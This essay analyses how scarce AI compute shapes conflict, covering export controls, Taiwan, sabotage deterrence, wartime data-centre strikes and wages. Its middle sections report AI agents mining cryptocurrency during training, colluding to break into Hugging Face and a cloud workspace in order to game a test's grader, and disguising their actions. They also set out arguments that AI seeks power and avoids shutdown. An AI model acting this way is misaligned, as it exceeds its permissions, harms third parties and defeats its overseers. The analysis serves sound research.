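American export controls on AI chips affect the risk of conflict in both directions. They slow a shift in power that American leaders fear, which gives those leaders less reason to consider harsher measures. But if Chinese leaders expect their disadvantage to keep growing, they have more reason to act early. Each side also has a commitment problem. China can't easily prove that it won't use the chips for military AI, and the United States can't promise that a future president will keep allowing sales. China therefore has a reason to build its own chip industry even in years when it is allowed to buy American chips.

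### Taiwan

Most of TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Many people argue that these factories protect the island, and call them a "silicon shield". They reason that a war would probably wreck the factories, that China needs some of their chips, and that many other countries depend on them so heavily that they might help defend Taiwan. In Fearon's terms, the shield raises the cost of war and lowers the attacker's chance of winning.

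The opposite argument is that the factories make Taiwan more tempting to attack. Export controls have reduced what China can get from TSMC, so China would lose less than the United States if production stopped. At the end of 2025, the United States had roughly 14 million H100-equivalents and China had 2 million, a gap of about 12 million. If the world's total rose to 53 million in 2026 and both countries kept their shares, the gap would grow to about 33 million. If TSMC's factories had stopped working at the start of the year, the gap would have grown far less. A Chinese government that cared only about the gap would have welcomed the shutdown.

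But a war over Taiwan would also cut off chips for China's phones, cars and factories, disrupt its trade and risk a fight with the United States, so slowing American AI seems a weak reason to start one. China's claim to the island is also much older than TSMC. Chips seem more likely to influence the timing of an attack that Chinese leaders already wanted for other reasons.

TSMC's new factories abroad weaken both arguments. As more chips come from Arizona and Japan, other countries lose less if Taiwan's factories stop, and an attacker gains less by stopping them. The next factories in both places will add few chips before 2028. If Chinese leaders wanted to cut off their rivals' chips, they would have more reason to do so before these factories produce many chips.

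Role-playing games offer some evidence of how people reason about rivalry over chips. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games of *Intelligence Rising* played between 2020 and 2024. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and large technology companies as they race to develop AI that would transform society. In around a third of the most recent games, compute was the leading factor in China's actions toward Taiwan, and Chinese forces invaded and took over TSMC's plants. Western AI companies then fell far behind because they could get chips only from factories elsewhere. In some of these games, China also restarted production for its own use.

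Military force usually played no major role in the games until the final stage. When players used it earlier, they did so mostly around Taiwan, sometimes as a blockade. This early use of force was important but rarely decided the game. Losing the chips slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the players trust one another less.

The results are a record of players' choices, not a forecast. Someone playing a Chinese leader doesn't face the casualties or economic damage of a real invasion. The designers also decide what an invasion can achieve, and a game that lets China restart captured fabs may make invading look too attractive. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe the game as implicitly zero-sum, which narrows the bargaining range just as caring only about one's lead does. Their account comes from the reflections of three facilitators, who may remember the dramatic games best.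 Still, it shows that some players who treat compute as the key to winning conclude without prompting that they should invade Taiwan.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In many of the games, the side that was losing the AI race attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. They call this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

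The argument starts from the prospect of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that built it could dominate its rivals if it kept control, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Either way, rivals would have a strong reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected sabotage would gain little by starting such a project.

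Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder, from mild measures to extreme ones:

- spying on a developer's staff and communications
- secretly damaging a training run, for example by tampering with data or making chips fail more often
- openly attacking a data centre's cooling or power supply with malicious software
- bombing data centres or power plants
- threatening targets that have nothing to do with AI

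They think the milder steps would usually be enough, because a large AI project is hard to protect. No current defence can reliably protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build, and the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

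To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states make clear in advance which steps they might take, build large data centres away from cities, and let rivals inspect enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. They cite as a precedent the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained vulnerable. A similar agreement could ban attempts to fortify AI data centres.

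One difficulty for states is knowing when to act against a rival's AI project. In nuclear deterrence, states respond to something unmistakable, such as missiles in the air, but an AI project becomes more dangerous gradually, and much of the progress may come from ideas, which satellites can't detect. A state could wait too long, or attack a project that posed no threat. Inspections would help, but a government with something to hide has the most reason to refuse them.

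Sabotage is also a weaker threat than nuclear retaliation, because it threatens delay rather than destruction. Developers can keep copies of a model in several places, so if a data centre is destroyed, they may lose time and chips but not the model itself. If a project is six months ahead and sabotage delays it by three, it is still ahead, and its rival has to strike again. The defenders learn from each attack and have another reason to retaliate.

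The proposal also has an internal tension. For deterrence to work, each side must know that the other is able and willing to attack. But Hendrycks and colleagues recommend secret cyberattacks partly because developers might mistake them for ordinary bugs, which would limit the diplomatic consequences. A developer who makes that mistake isn't deterred, and if the attacker admits what it did, it loses the benefit of secrecy and risks escalation.

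The greatest danger is that a state that expects sabotage may strike first, or hurry to finish before the attack comes. Powell lists first-strike advantages among the causes of commitment problems. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons could also start the kind of war the arrangement is meant to prevent. In *Intelligence Rising*, the losing side's attacks often came at the end, when little time remained to negotiate, and military conflict never improved the outcome.

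Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that rival states can already attack each other's AI projects, whether or not anyone approves, and that clear rules would make this less dangerous. They also see the standoff as temporary, a way to gain time for verification. That is a reasonable case for clearer communication between governments, but it doesn't show that the standoff would be stable. The standoff also depends on data centres being large and visible. If developers could build dangerous AI with far fewer chips, rivals would have trouble finding the projects.

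### Attacks on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, after American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone also landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the Uptime Institute called the drone strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider.

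AWS divides each region into zones with their own power and cooling, so that the others can take over if one fails. Iranian drones knocked out two of the three zones in the Emirates. Several banks and payment companies reported disruptions, as did the ride-hailing service Careem. AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) points out that AWS's guards, fences and cameras are meant to keep out intruders, and that the buildings are too large to hide.

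Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS does work for the US military there. AWS declined to comment. A US Air Force contractor said that classified work stays in separate facilities, but that some contractors' data might have been affected.

In April the Guards threatened Nvidia, Microsoft and other American technology companies, and then the planned Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi, whose backers include OpenAI. In July they claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles in retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant. Nobody had independently confirmed the claim, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026), and Amazon's cloud region there had already been offline for months.

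Data centres became targets in Russia's war against Ukraine as well. In October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, reportedly in retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukrainian facilities. The strikes disrupted email, payments and navigation. The sites also housed three supercomputers with Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia would struggle to replace because of restrictions on advanced chips, Mint's *Decoded* reports. Ukraine later hit a data centre that the Russian bank Sberbank was building.

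One of the Yandex sites was a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga, which Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* describes as Russia's largest data centre. Stargate's planned site in Abu Dhabi would have about sixteen times that capacity. Another attack damaged a site in Vladimir, according to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026), a Russian ballistic missile destroyed the equipment in a data centre of the Ukrainian telecoms company Datagroup on 19 October. The company said it could not restore operations there.

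These attacks are conflict in the strict sense, since the attackers used force to deny the other side its computers. But scarce compute didn't start either war, and the stated reasons for the attacks were military use and retaliation. Fearon's model explains why states start fighting, but not how they choose targets during a war. An army at war attacks whatever hurts the enemy with acceptable losses, and a data centre that serves banks and government offices is a large target that can't move. Scarcity made the damage worse in Russia's case, because money alone was not enough to replace the chips.

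The attacks support the claim by Hendrycks and colleagues that data centres are hard to defend, though an attacker apparently needs only a cheap drone, not a hypersonic missile. They give less reason to think that such attacks could stop an AI project. In September AWS said it could not recover data stored only at two of the damaged sites, but that most customers had resumed work in other regions using backups or surviving copies. An AI developer with spare chips and copies of its model elsewhere could do the same, though this would be harder if chips were so scarce that nobody had any to spare.

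Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that six months after the first attack, AWS still had no date for reopening the damaged sites, and the Emirates were considering underground data centres. A government that wants to protect its banks from drones has good reason to build underground data centres, but a rival that relies on the threat of sabotage may see them as preparation for an AI project it could no longer stop.

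## Whether AI systems would seek computing power for themselves

Governments and companies compete for chips because people have decided they need them. AI systems would become rivals in their own right only if some sought chips to pursue goals that nobody had given them.

### Using compute and claiming it

Suppose a drug company gives an AI agent 100 GPUs and asks it to find molecules that bind to a certain protein. The agent uses all 100 day and night, then asks its manager for another 50 and gets them. The claim to the GPUs still belongs to the company, no matter how many the agent uses.

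Now suppose the manager refuses, and the agent starts running jobs on another department's chips. Nobody asked it to do this, but it is still using the chips to look for molecules. The company could probably stop it by giving it more chips or an easier task. If the agent instead kept the chips after the project ended, hid them from the company and used them to run copies of itself, it would be a claimant in the full sense. More chips or a new task might then not stop it.

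In both cases, an outsider would see only that an AI system had used chips without permission. To tell the cases apart, the outsider would need to know the system's goal in using the chips.

### The argument from instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, try to acquire computing power and other resources, keep themselves running and protect their goals. He called these tendencies "basic AI drives". The philosopher Nick Bostrom refined the idea into the thesis of instrumental convergence, which he discussed further in a 2014 book. An instrumental goal is something an agent wants as a means to something else, as most people want money. Applied to compute, the argument has four premises:

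1. The system chooses its actions by how well it expects them to serve some goal.
2. More compute would help it achieve almost any goal it might have.
3. It can get more compute at a cost lower than the benefit.
4. Nothing else that it cares about outweighs the gain.

If all four are true, the system will try to get more compute, whatever its goal is.

The first premise applies better to an agent that works on a project for days than to a chatbot that answers one question. Goldstein expects it to apply to future AI systems, because companies that want to automate most human work need systems that can make and carry out long plans.

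The second premise matters most to the argument. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, imagined a machine that turns the whole Earth into computers to help it prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics. The machine wants the computers only for the proof and has no hostility to people.

Compute is unusually useful to an AI system because the system can use more chips to run more copies of itself, whereas a rich person can hire assistants but can't buy a second self with the same knowledge and goals. More chips also let an AI system think for longer about each problem or train a better successor. Training a successor is risky, however, because the new system might have different goals, which is a problem human developers already face.

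Whether the third premise holds depends on the system's situation. A system that steals compute risks being caught and switched off, and that risk is high for a weak system under close watch. Good behaviour by such a system is therefore poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise, and about whether trained systems choose their actions in the way the first premise describes.

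### What the formal results show

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a mathematical model of an agent in a universe divided into regions. The agent can act in every region. Some actions need resources, and some produce more resources than they use. The agent scores the final state of each region and chooses the plan with the highest total score.

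The main example is a universe made of bits, each of which is 0 or 1. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a bit to gain one unit of energy, and spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose it cares about region A, which contains ten 0s, but not about region B, which contains ten bits of either value. If the agent left B alone, it could convert only five of A's bits, because it would have to destroy the other five for energy. By destroying all of B, it can convert all ten. Anyone living in B would lose everything, even though the agent wasn't hostile to them.

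Under the general theorem, every best plan collects resources from a region if those resources would let the agent do strictly better elsewhere and it can collect them without a net loss. This holds even if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as it cares less than it stands to gain. For example, suppose chips from somebody else's data centre would raise an agent's score elsewhere by 10, and the state of that data centre can change its score by at most 3. Every best plan then takes resources from the data centre. If the state of the data centre could change the score by as much as 12, the theorem would not determine whether every best plan does so.

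Benson-Tilsen and Soares's proof relies on the fact that an agent can leave spare resources unused, so having them never hurts. Their model also assumes that the agent finds the best plan without effort, so it omits one of the main reasons a real AI system might want compute, which is to think for longer. They leave the incentive to acquire computing power to future work on agents with limited reasoning. Their theorem supports the claim about resources in general, but the argument for compute in particular is still informal.

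Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* how many goals favour keeping options open. In a small decision tree that illustrates the idea, an agent can either finish a report on its present server and stop, or obtain a second server and then choose between running a long simulation and training a new model.

| First move | What the agent can end up doing | Chance that its favourite outcome is here | Average value of the best outcome here |
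|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Finish the report | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Right | Run the simulation or train the model | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The table assumes that the agent's value for each of the three outcomes is a random number between 0 and 1. Each outcome is therefore equally likely to be its favourite, and two of them lie to the right. The last column is close to what Turner and colleagues call power, which is how well an agent can do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. If nine outcomes lay to the right instead of two, nine goals in ten would favour going right.

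The tendency to go right doesn't depend on the random values behind these numbers. Swapping the values of the report and the simulation turns every goal that favours the report into one that favours the simulation, and vice versa. An agent that most wants to train the model goes right either way, so more goals favour the right-hand branch. Turner and colleagues prove that this holds wherever one branch contains a copy of the other's options plus some extra ones. Shutting an agent down usually leaves it with very few options, so most goals favour staying on.

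The theorem also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. In the simplest case, an agent that cares only about its next step is equally likely to choose either option. Turner and colleagues make no claim about when AI systems might seek power on a large scale.

### From most goals to the goals of trained systems

Both results describe agents that choose the best possible plan, and no real system does. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) partly answers this by extending the result to agents that come within a small margin of the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a system which only approximates the ideal agent would probably take the same resources if it could work out how. However, a trained model may follow habits that worked in training without calculating what would serve a goal, and so may not approximate such an agent at all.

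The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, as *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* explains, distinguishes the claim that power would be useful for a wide range of goals from the claim that very capable agents will actually pursue it. More money would help most people with their plans, yet many turn down better-paid jobs because they like their work or their colleagues. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad describes the thesis he is examining as containing both claims, that agents will find power useful and will therefore pursue it. Getting from the first claim to the second requires the fourth premise, that nothing else outweighs the gain.

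Developers also don't pick goals at random, so counting all possible goals gives little idea of what training will produce. For example, an agent rewarded only for being switched off has the most power when it is off, by the definition that Turner and colleagues use. That goal is one among countless others, but developers can choose to train for it.

Defenders of the argument can reply that developers mostly reward agents for finishing tasks. If an agent gets the same reward whether or not it took chips without permission, training gives it no reason to leave them alone. If taking them raises its success rate, training will encourage it to take them. The formal results then work as a warning that developers have to provide a reason for restraint, not as a prediction of what any particular system will do.

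*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but suggests that the claim may have limited use for prediction. One reason is that an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. Suppose an AI system can either lease 1,000 GPUs for a year and keep its owner's trust, or seize 10,000 that somebody may switch off tomorrow. Which option gives it more power depends on what it wants to do, so someone who knows only that it wants power can't predict which it will choose.

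### Does a limited task need limited compute?

An AI agent can want ever more compute even when its task is limited, because more compute can make success a little more certain. This can be true even of tasks that seem to need little compute, such as booking a flight. For example, if each copy of an agent independently has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem, running more copies raises the chance that at least one will solve it.

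| Copies | Chance that at least one succeeds | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | |
| 10 | 65% | 55 percentage points |
| 50 | 99.5% | 34 percentage points |
| 100 | 99.997% | 0.5 percentage points |

If each copy of an AI agent has an independent 10% chance of completing a task, success is worth $1,000, and each copy costs $1 to run, an agent that weighs the cost will stop at 44 copies, because the next one would add less than $1 of expected value. If the agent takes chips without paying for them, another copy always adds some expected value, and only the risk of being caught or a rule against theft gives it a reason to stop. Real copies tend to make the same mistakes, so each added copy would help less than in this example.

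A developer can therefore limit an agent's demand for compute by making it bear the cost. Another approach, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed in 1956, is to build agents that accept any plan that is good enough. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this alone makes a system safe, because building a powerful second agent to do the job could also count as good enough. They accept that their theorem doesn't apply to systems that don't maximise, and they regard research on such systems as one of two ways to avoid the problem. The other is to give the agent goals that include what people want for the places they live in.

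Some critics think that intelligent systems would learn to cooperate anyway, since cooperation is also useful for most goals. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, agents cooperate only while it brings them more than taking resources by force would. The balance of power therefore matters, as it does in the bargaining model of war.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes the best-known case from an actual system, in which an AI agent called ROME mined cryptocurrency during training. ROME writes software and carries out other long tasks. Researchers linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, were training it by letting it practise with tools and rewarding success. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's security system reported a burst of violations from their training servers, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

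The researchers first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. They compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic occurred while the agent was running code, and that the agent had started the actions itself. It had used some of the GPUs allotted to its training for mining, and in one case it had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. These actions were neither part of its tasks nor needed to complete them.

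This is the closest match so far to Omohundro's prediction. An agent diverted compute from its owner's purpose and used it to mine a currency that could buy more compute. The violations happened repeatedly, so a one-off accident is a less likely explanation.

*Let It Flow* calls the behaviour one of several "instrumental side effects" of training. But an action is instrumental only if it serves some further goal, and the researchers don't identify one. Their description of the incident omits the amount of compute or money involved and the agent's reasoning. If the agent had no way to spend what it mined, mining couldn't have helped it with its tasks. It may have been trying actions more or less at random, or repeating patterns from the code it had learned from. The researchers investigated their own system, and no outsider has confirmed their explanation.

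They responded by creating training tasks with hidden security traps, along with examples of an agent completing the tasks safely. If such training works, it supports the objection that developers can shape what systems want. The training could also teach an agent to avoid the kinds of violations it has seen without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

### Tests of whether models can obtain compute

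An AI system can't become a serious claimant to computing power unless it can obtain some. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself without human help. These skills include obtaining money and computing power, and keeping copies running. The best models of the time could start rented servers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to keep copies running reliably. Models have improved a great deal since then, so those failures now offer little reassurance about what current models can do.

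Because the testers told the models what to do, a high score would show that a model could obtain compute if asked, as many customers might want it to, but not whether it would do so unasked. The agent in the ROME incident did act without being asked, but nobody knows how much compute it could have obtained.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the reports that followed in August. The most detailed independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and examined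 about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

OpenAI had given the agents ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a practice program through one particular weakness. The test's designers estimate that they accidentally made 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks impossible. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

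The agents soon found a way to produce the answers the test required without doing the tasks. But they believed a grader would read the record of their work and reject answers obtained this way, so they tried to find out how the grading worked. They broke into Hugging Face partly to look for the grader's code or records of other test runs. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had no such grader, and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

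METR used AI systems to classify the reasons 100 agents gave in their written reasoning around the time they joined. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
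| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Restarting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

AI systems made these classifications. METR didn't have time to check them carefully, and it found the same systems unreliable in other parts of the investigation. METR judged overall that the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader, and the AI systems classified this as the main reason for about 60 of the 100. Wanting more computing capacity for its own sake doesn't appear in the list.

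The agents did take computing resources, though. Before the attack they had broken into somebody else's rented cloud workspace, which they used to reach the internet and later to attack Hugging Face. By 13 July some of them had also gained administrator rights over one of OpenAI's internal systems, and METR isn't sure what they used these for, if anything. These actions, together with the interest 66 agents showed in infrastructure or credentials, look like small-scale instrumental convergence, because hundreds of agents with different tasks came to seek the same kinds of access. But their goals were more alike than their tasks, since they were all trying to pass the same test.

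The way the agents treated their own resources is some evidence against a drive for compute. Each agent had a limited budget for its run, and an agent that wanted computing power for itself would probably have protected that budget. Some agents that had nearly used up their budgets volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but might help the others. One agent with a very large budget left agreed to give it up, though METR couldn't establish what happened next.

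The agents might, however, have been protecting resources as a group. Roughly 95 per cent of them were copies of one OpenAI research model. If a copy cares about what all the copies achieve together, it loses little by giving up its own budget to help the others. Agents often wrote about helping "the collective". METR notes that developers had trained agents to work together in some situations, which could explain this even if the agents had no shared wish for resources.

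A system can therefore take other people's computers by force or theft without any lasting desire for compute. It made little difference to Hugging Face whether the agents wanted its servers or only wanted to pass a test. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot. The attack is strong evidence that agents will break rules and cooperate on a large scale to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that they want chips for ends of their own.

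### Telling a lasting drive from a by-product

Researchers could distinguish the two by changing an agent's circumstances and watching whether it still seeks compute.

| Change | If the agent seeks compute only for the task | If it has a lasting drive |
|---|---|---|
| Give it a task that needs very little compute | It stops seeking more | It continues |
| Give it all the compute the task can use | It stops seeking more | It tries to get a surplus |
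| End the task | It gives up what it has | It keeps or hides some |
| Make extra compute lower its test score | It refuses the compute | It accepts a lower score |

If an agent kept its chips after a single task, that wouldn't settle whether it wanted them for itself, because it might not have realised that the task was over. The same behaviour across many unrelated tasks would be much more convincing, especially if the agent hid it. The agent would also have to be unaware of the test, since one that wanted compute might behave well until the testers had gone. Written records of its reasoning would help only if researchers could trust them. In the Hugging Face case, about 7 per cent of the records METR examined contained actions that the agents had deliberately disguised, though METR found only small trials of this.

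The Hugging Face attack gives a partial answer. One of the main coordinating agents appeared to lose interest once others found no link between Hugging Face's computers and the practice programs. An agent that cared only about the task would be expected to lose interest at that point, but this agent's run ended soon afterwards, so METR couldn't be sure that it had. To answer the question for the ROME incident, researchers would need to know whether mining was more common in some tasks than in others, and whether the agent ever tried to use the proceeds.

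An AI system that seeks compute only as a by-product of another goal could also do so for a long time. More compute will keep helping an agent that runs a business for years, so the agent may behave as if it had its own drive to acquire compute until its owner ends the assignment. The distinction between a by-product and a drive therefore matters less in practice when developers give agents longer and more open-ended assignments. The owner's ability to end the assignment matters more, because an agent that resists being stopped has put its goal ahead of its owner's wishes.

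Researchers need more than records to study how such behaviour arises. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. They could then repeat a task under different conditions and look for when in training the behaviour began. This isn't currently possible for the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. METR couldn't run it, and OpenAI says it has deactivated and encrypted the model and cut off access even for its own researchers.

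## Scarce computing power, human wages and trade with AI systems

Even if chips are scarce, people and AI systems might trade instead of fighting over them. Several economists and philosophers argue that scarce computing power would keep human work valuable even if AI could do every job better, because chips would be too precious to use on jobs that people could do.

### Comparative advantage

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein describe a lawyer, Alice, who bills $1,000 an hour. Betty, an accountant, takes an hour to prepare Alice's tax return and charges $300. Alice could do it herself in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in fees, so she hires Betty. Betty has what economists call a comparative advantage in tax returns. She is slower at them than Alice, but she gives up less by doing them.

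Alice hires Betty because Alice's time is limited. An AI system can copy itself and work on many jobs at once, so it is limited by the number of chips it can use. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, concludes that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than people at every job. In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour doctor's appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor would produce only $200 in that appointment. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine, so the human doctor keeps the appointment.

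This works only while chips are too scarce for the AI to do both jobs. If the hospital's owner had twice as much computing power and no additional engineering work worth $1,000, the AI would take over the appointment too.

Salib and Goldstein apply the argument to AI systems with goals of their own. They imagine one whose goal is to find as many prime numbers as possible and that can maintain its servers better than any human technician. Steering repair robots would take chip time away from the search for primes, so the system hires people to do the repairs and pays them with something that takes little computing power to produce, such as a vaccine formula.

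For such trade to last, the AI system must remain short of something that people don't need, and must always have a valuable use for more of it. Chips could meet both conditions, because people can live without them and an AI system that searches for primes will always have more to find. But if the AI system ran short of electricity instead, people would compete with it for energy that they need to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to take the power and maintain its own servers than to trade.

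### The wage ceiling

Betty can't charge Alice more than $500, because Alice would then do the tax return herself. Scarce chips limit wages in the same way. If AI can do all of a person's work, an employer has no financial reason to pay that person more than the AI would cost:

highest hourly wage = rent of a chip-hour × chip-hours needed for one hour of the person's work

Suppose one chip-hour does three hours of bookkeeping, so an hour of bookkeeping takes a third of a chip-hour. The table also shows what happens if better software lets a chip-hour do thirty hours of bookkeeping.

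| Rent per chip-hour | Ceiling if a chip-hour does 3 hours of work | Ceiling if it does 30 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $33.33 | $3.33 |
| $10 | $3.33 | $0.33 |
| $3 | $1.00 | $0.10 |

Some chips rented for around $3 an hour in 2026, yet bookkeepers earned far more than a dollar an hour. Chip prices put a ceiling on wages only when AI can do the whole job. As long as someone has to find the missing receipts and take responsibility for the accounts, an employer can't replace the bookkeeper with chips, however cheap they are. Cheap chips may even raise the bookkeeper's pay by making each hour more productive. The ceiling is also higher if the AI needs supervision or if customers prefer to deal with a person.

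Cheaper chips lower the ceiling on wages, so people who sell their labour and people who buy AI services have opposing interests in how many chips factories make, though many people do both. A bookkeeper's 2,000 hours of work a year would take an AI system about 667 chip-hours. A year's wages at the ceiling buy exactly that many chip-hours, whether a chip rents for $100 or $3 an hour. If the price falls from $100 to $3, the bookkeeper can afford as much AI as before but much less food and housing, unless those become cheaper too.

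Better software can have the same effect without new chips. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the chip-hours needed for bookkeeping fell that fast while the rent stayed at $100, the ceiling would drop from $33 to about $2.60 within a year. The drop could well be smaller, because Epoch AI measured performance in maths, science and games of skill rather than bookkeeping, and because rents might rise as each chip-hour became more useful.

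### How many AI workers could the chips run?

Rents also depend on how much work the world's chips can do compared with how much people want done. Early estimates started from the chips used to train a model. *Counting AGIs* quotes an estimate that the chips used to train GPT-4 could run about 300,000 copies of it, each producing ten words a second. GPT-4 was reportedly trained on 25,000 chips, so that is about twelve copies per chip. The paper also quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who expected that by about 2027 the chips used to train a model could run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed.

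In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at the same time if they used frontier models, or billions if they used efficient open models. It based the estimate on the supply of HBM because a chip's memory limits how many agents it can run at once. It also used the cost of an hour of an agent's work and tests of how fast chips can serve models.

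An AI agent that runs day and night works 8,760 hours a year, over four times as many as a full-time employee. Running nonstop at human speed, Epoch AI's 33 million to 171 million agents would do the work of about 145 million to 750 million people.

Speed can matter even more than hours. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a post on a personal blog, estimates that the world's chips could run only 6.8 million "digital employees", which could write as much code and as many documents as 68 million to 680 million people. An agent that has to click through menus in ordinary desktop software would be no faster than a person. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run a million copies at 50 times human speed on 6 per cent of its compute. That equals 50 million copies at human speed, or more than 800 million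 if the company used all its compute this way.

Suppose that 16 million H100-equivalents are running, which is the upper estimate for the end of 2025. Suppose also that their owners use half of this capacity for AI workers, and that each chip-hour does three hours of human work. The chips would then do the work of about 105 million full-time employees, or around 3 per cent of the world's roughly 3.5 billion workers. Each row below changes one assumption to show how much it affects the result.

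| Assumption changed | Full-time workers |
|---|---|
| None | 105 million |
| 12 million chips running | 79 million |
| 53 million chips running | 348 million |
| A tenth of capacity for AI workers | 21 million |
| A chip-hour does 0.3 hours of human work | 11 million |
| A chip-hour does 30 hours of human work | 1.05 billion |

The amount of human work that a chip-hour can do matters most. It is also the hardest number to estimate because it varies so much from job to job, falling to zero for jobs that AI can't do at all.

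### Restrepo's model of work after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens to wages in the long run if AI can do every kind of work. He is an economist at Yale and a member of Anthropic's economic advisory council. He assumes that developers eventually find a way to do each task with a finite amount of compute, and that the supply of compute grows without limit.

He divides work into two kinds. The economy can't keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy. It can grow without more supplementary work, which might include the arts, hospitality and, he suggests, academic economics.

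Restrepo finds that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. This is consistent with comparative advantage, which doesn't reserve any essential work for people. Suppose that AI did all the engineering and people did all the farming. As the number of chips grew, engineering would expand while farming stayed the same. Food would become so expensive that moving some chips and robots into farming would be profitable. People could still farm, but they would compete with AI.

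If all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo's formula for output in the long run is simple:

output = A × (Q + H)

Q is the amount of compute in the economy, H is the amount it would take to replace all human labour, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Labour counts as additional compute, for a total of Q + H, so people are useful because they save chips. The rent on a unit of compute is A, and a worker earns A times the compute needed to replace that worker, which equals the wage ceiling. People who do supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than that, since otherwise automating it would be profitable.

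The share of income that goes to workers is H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and uses figures of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. Even at the bottom of that range, 8 billion human brains would have 8,000 times the present computing capacity. He cites an estimate that computing capacity could one day reach 10⁵⁴, which would leave workers with almost none of the world's income.

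Wages can be decent even if they make up a vanishing share of the economy, provided the economy is huge. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI if compute and human skill were the only scarce inputs. If they were lower, a group of workers could move to a zone without AI and produce what they produced before, and the economy would gain from letting them. Some workers could still lose a great deal, because the result covers only total wages.

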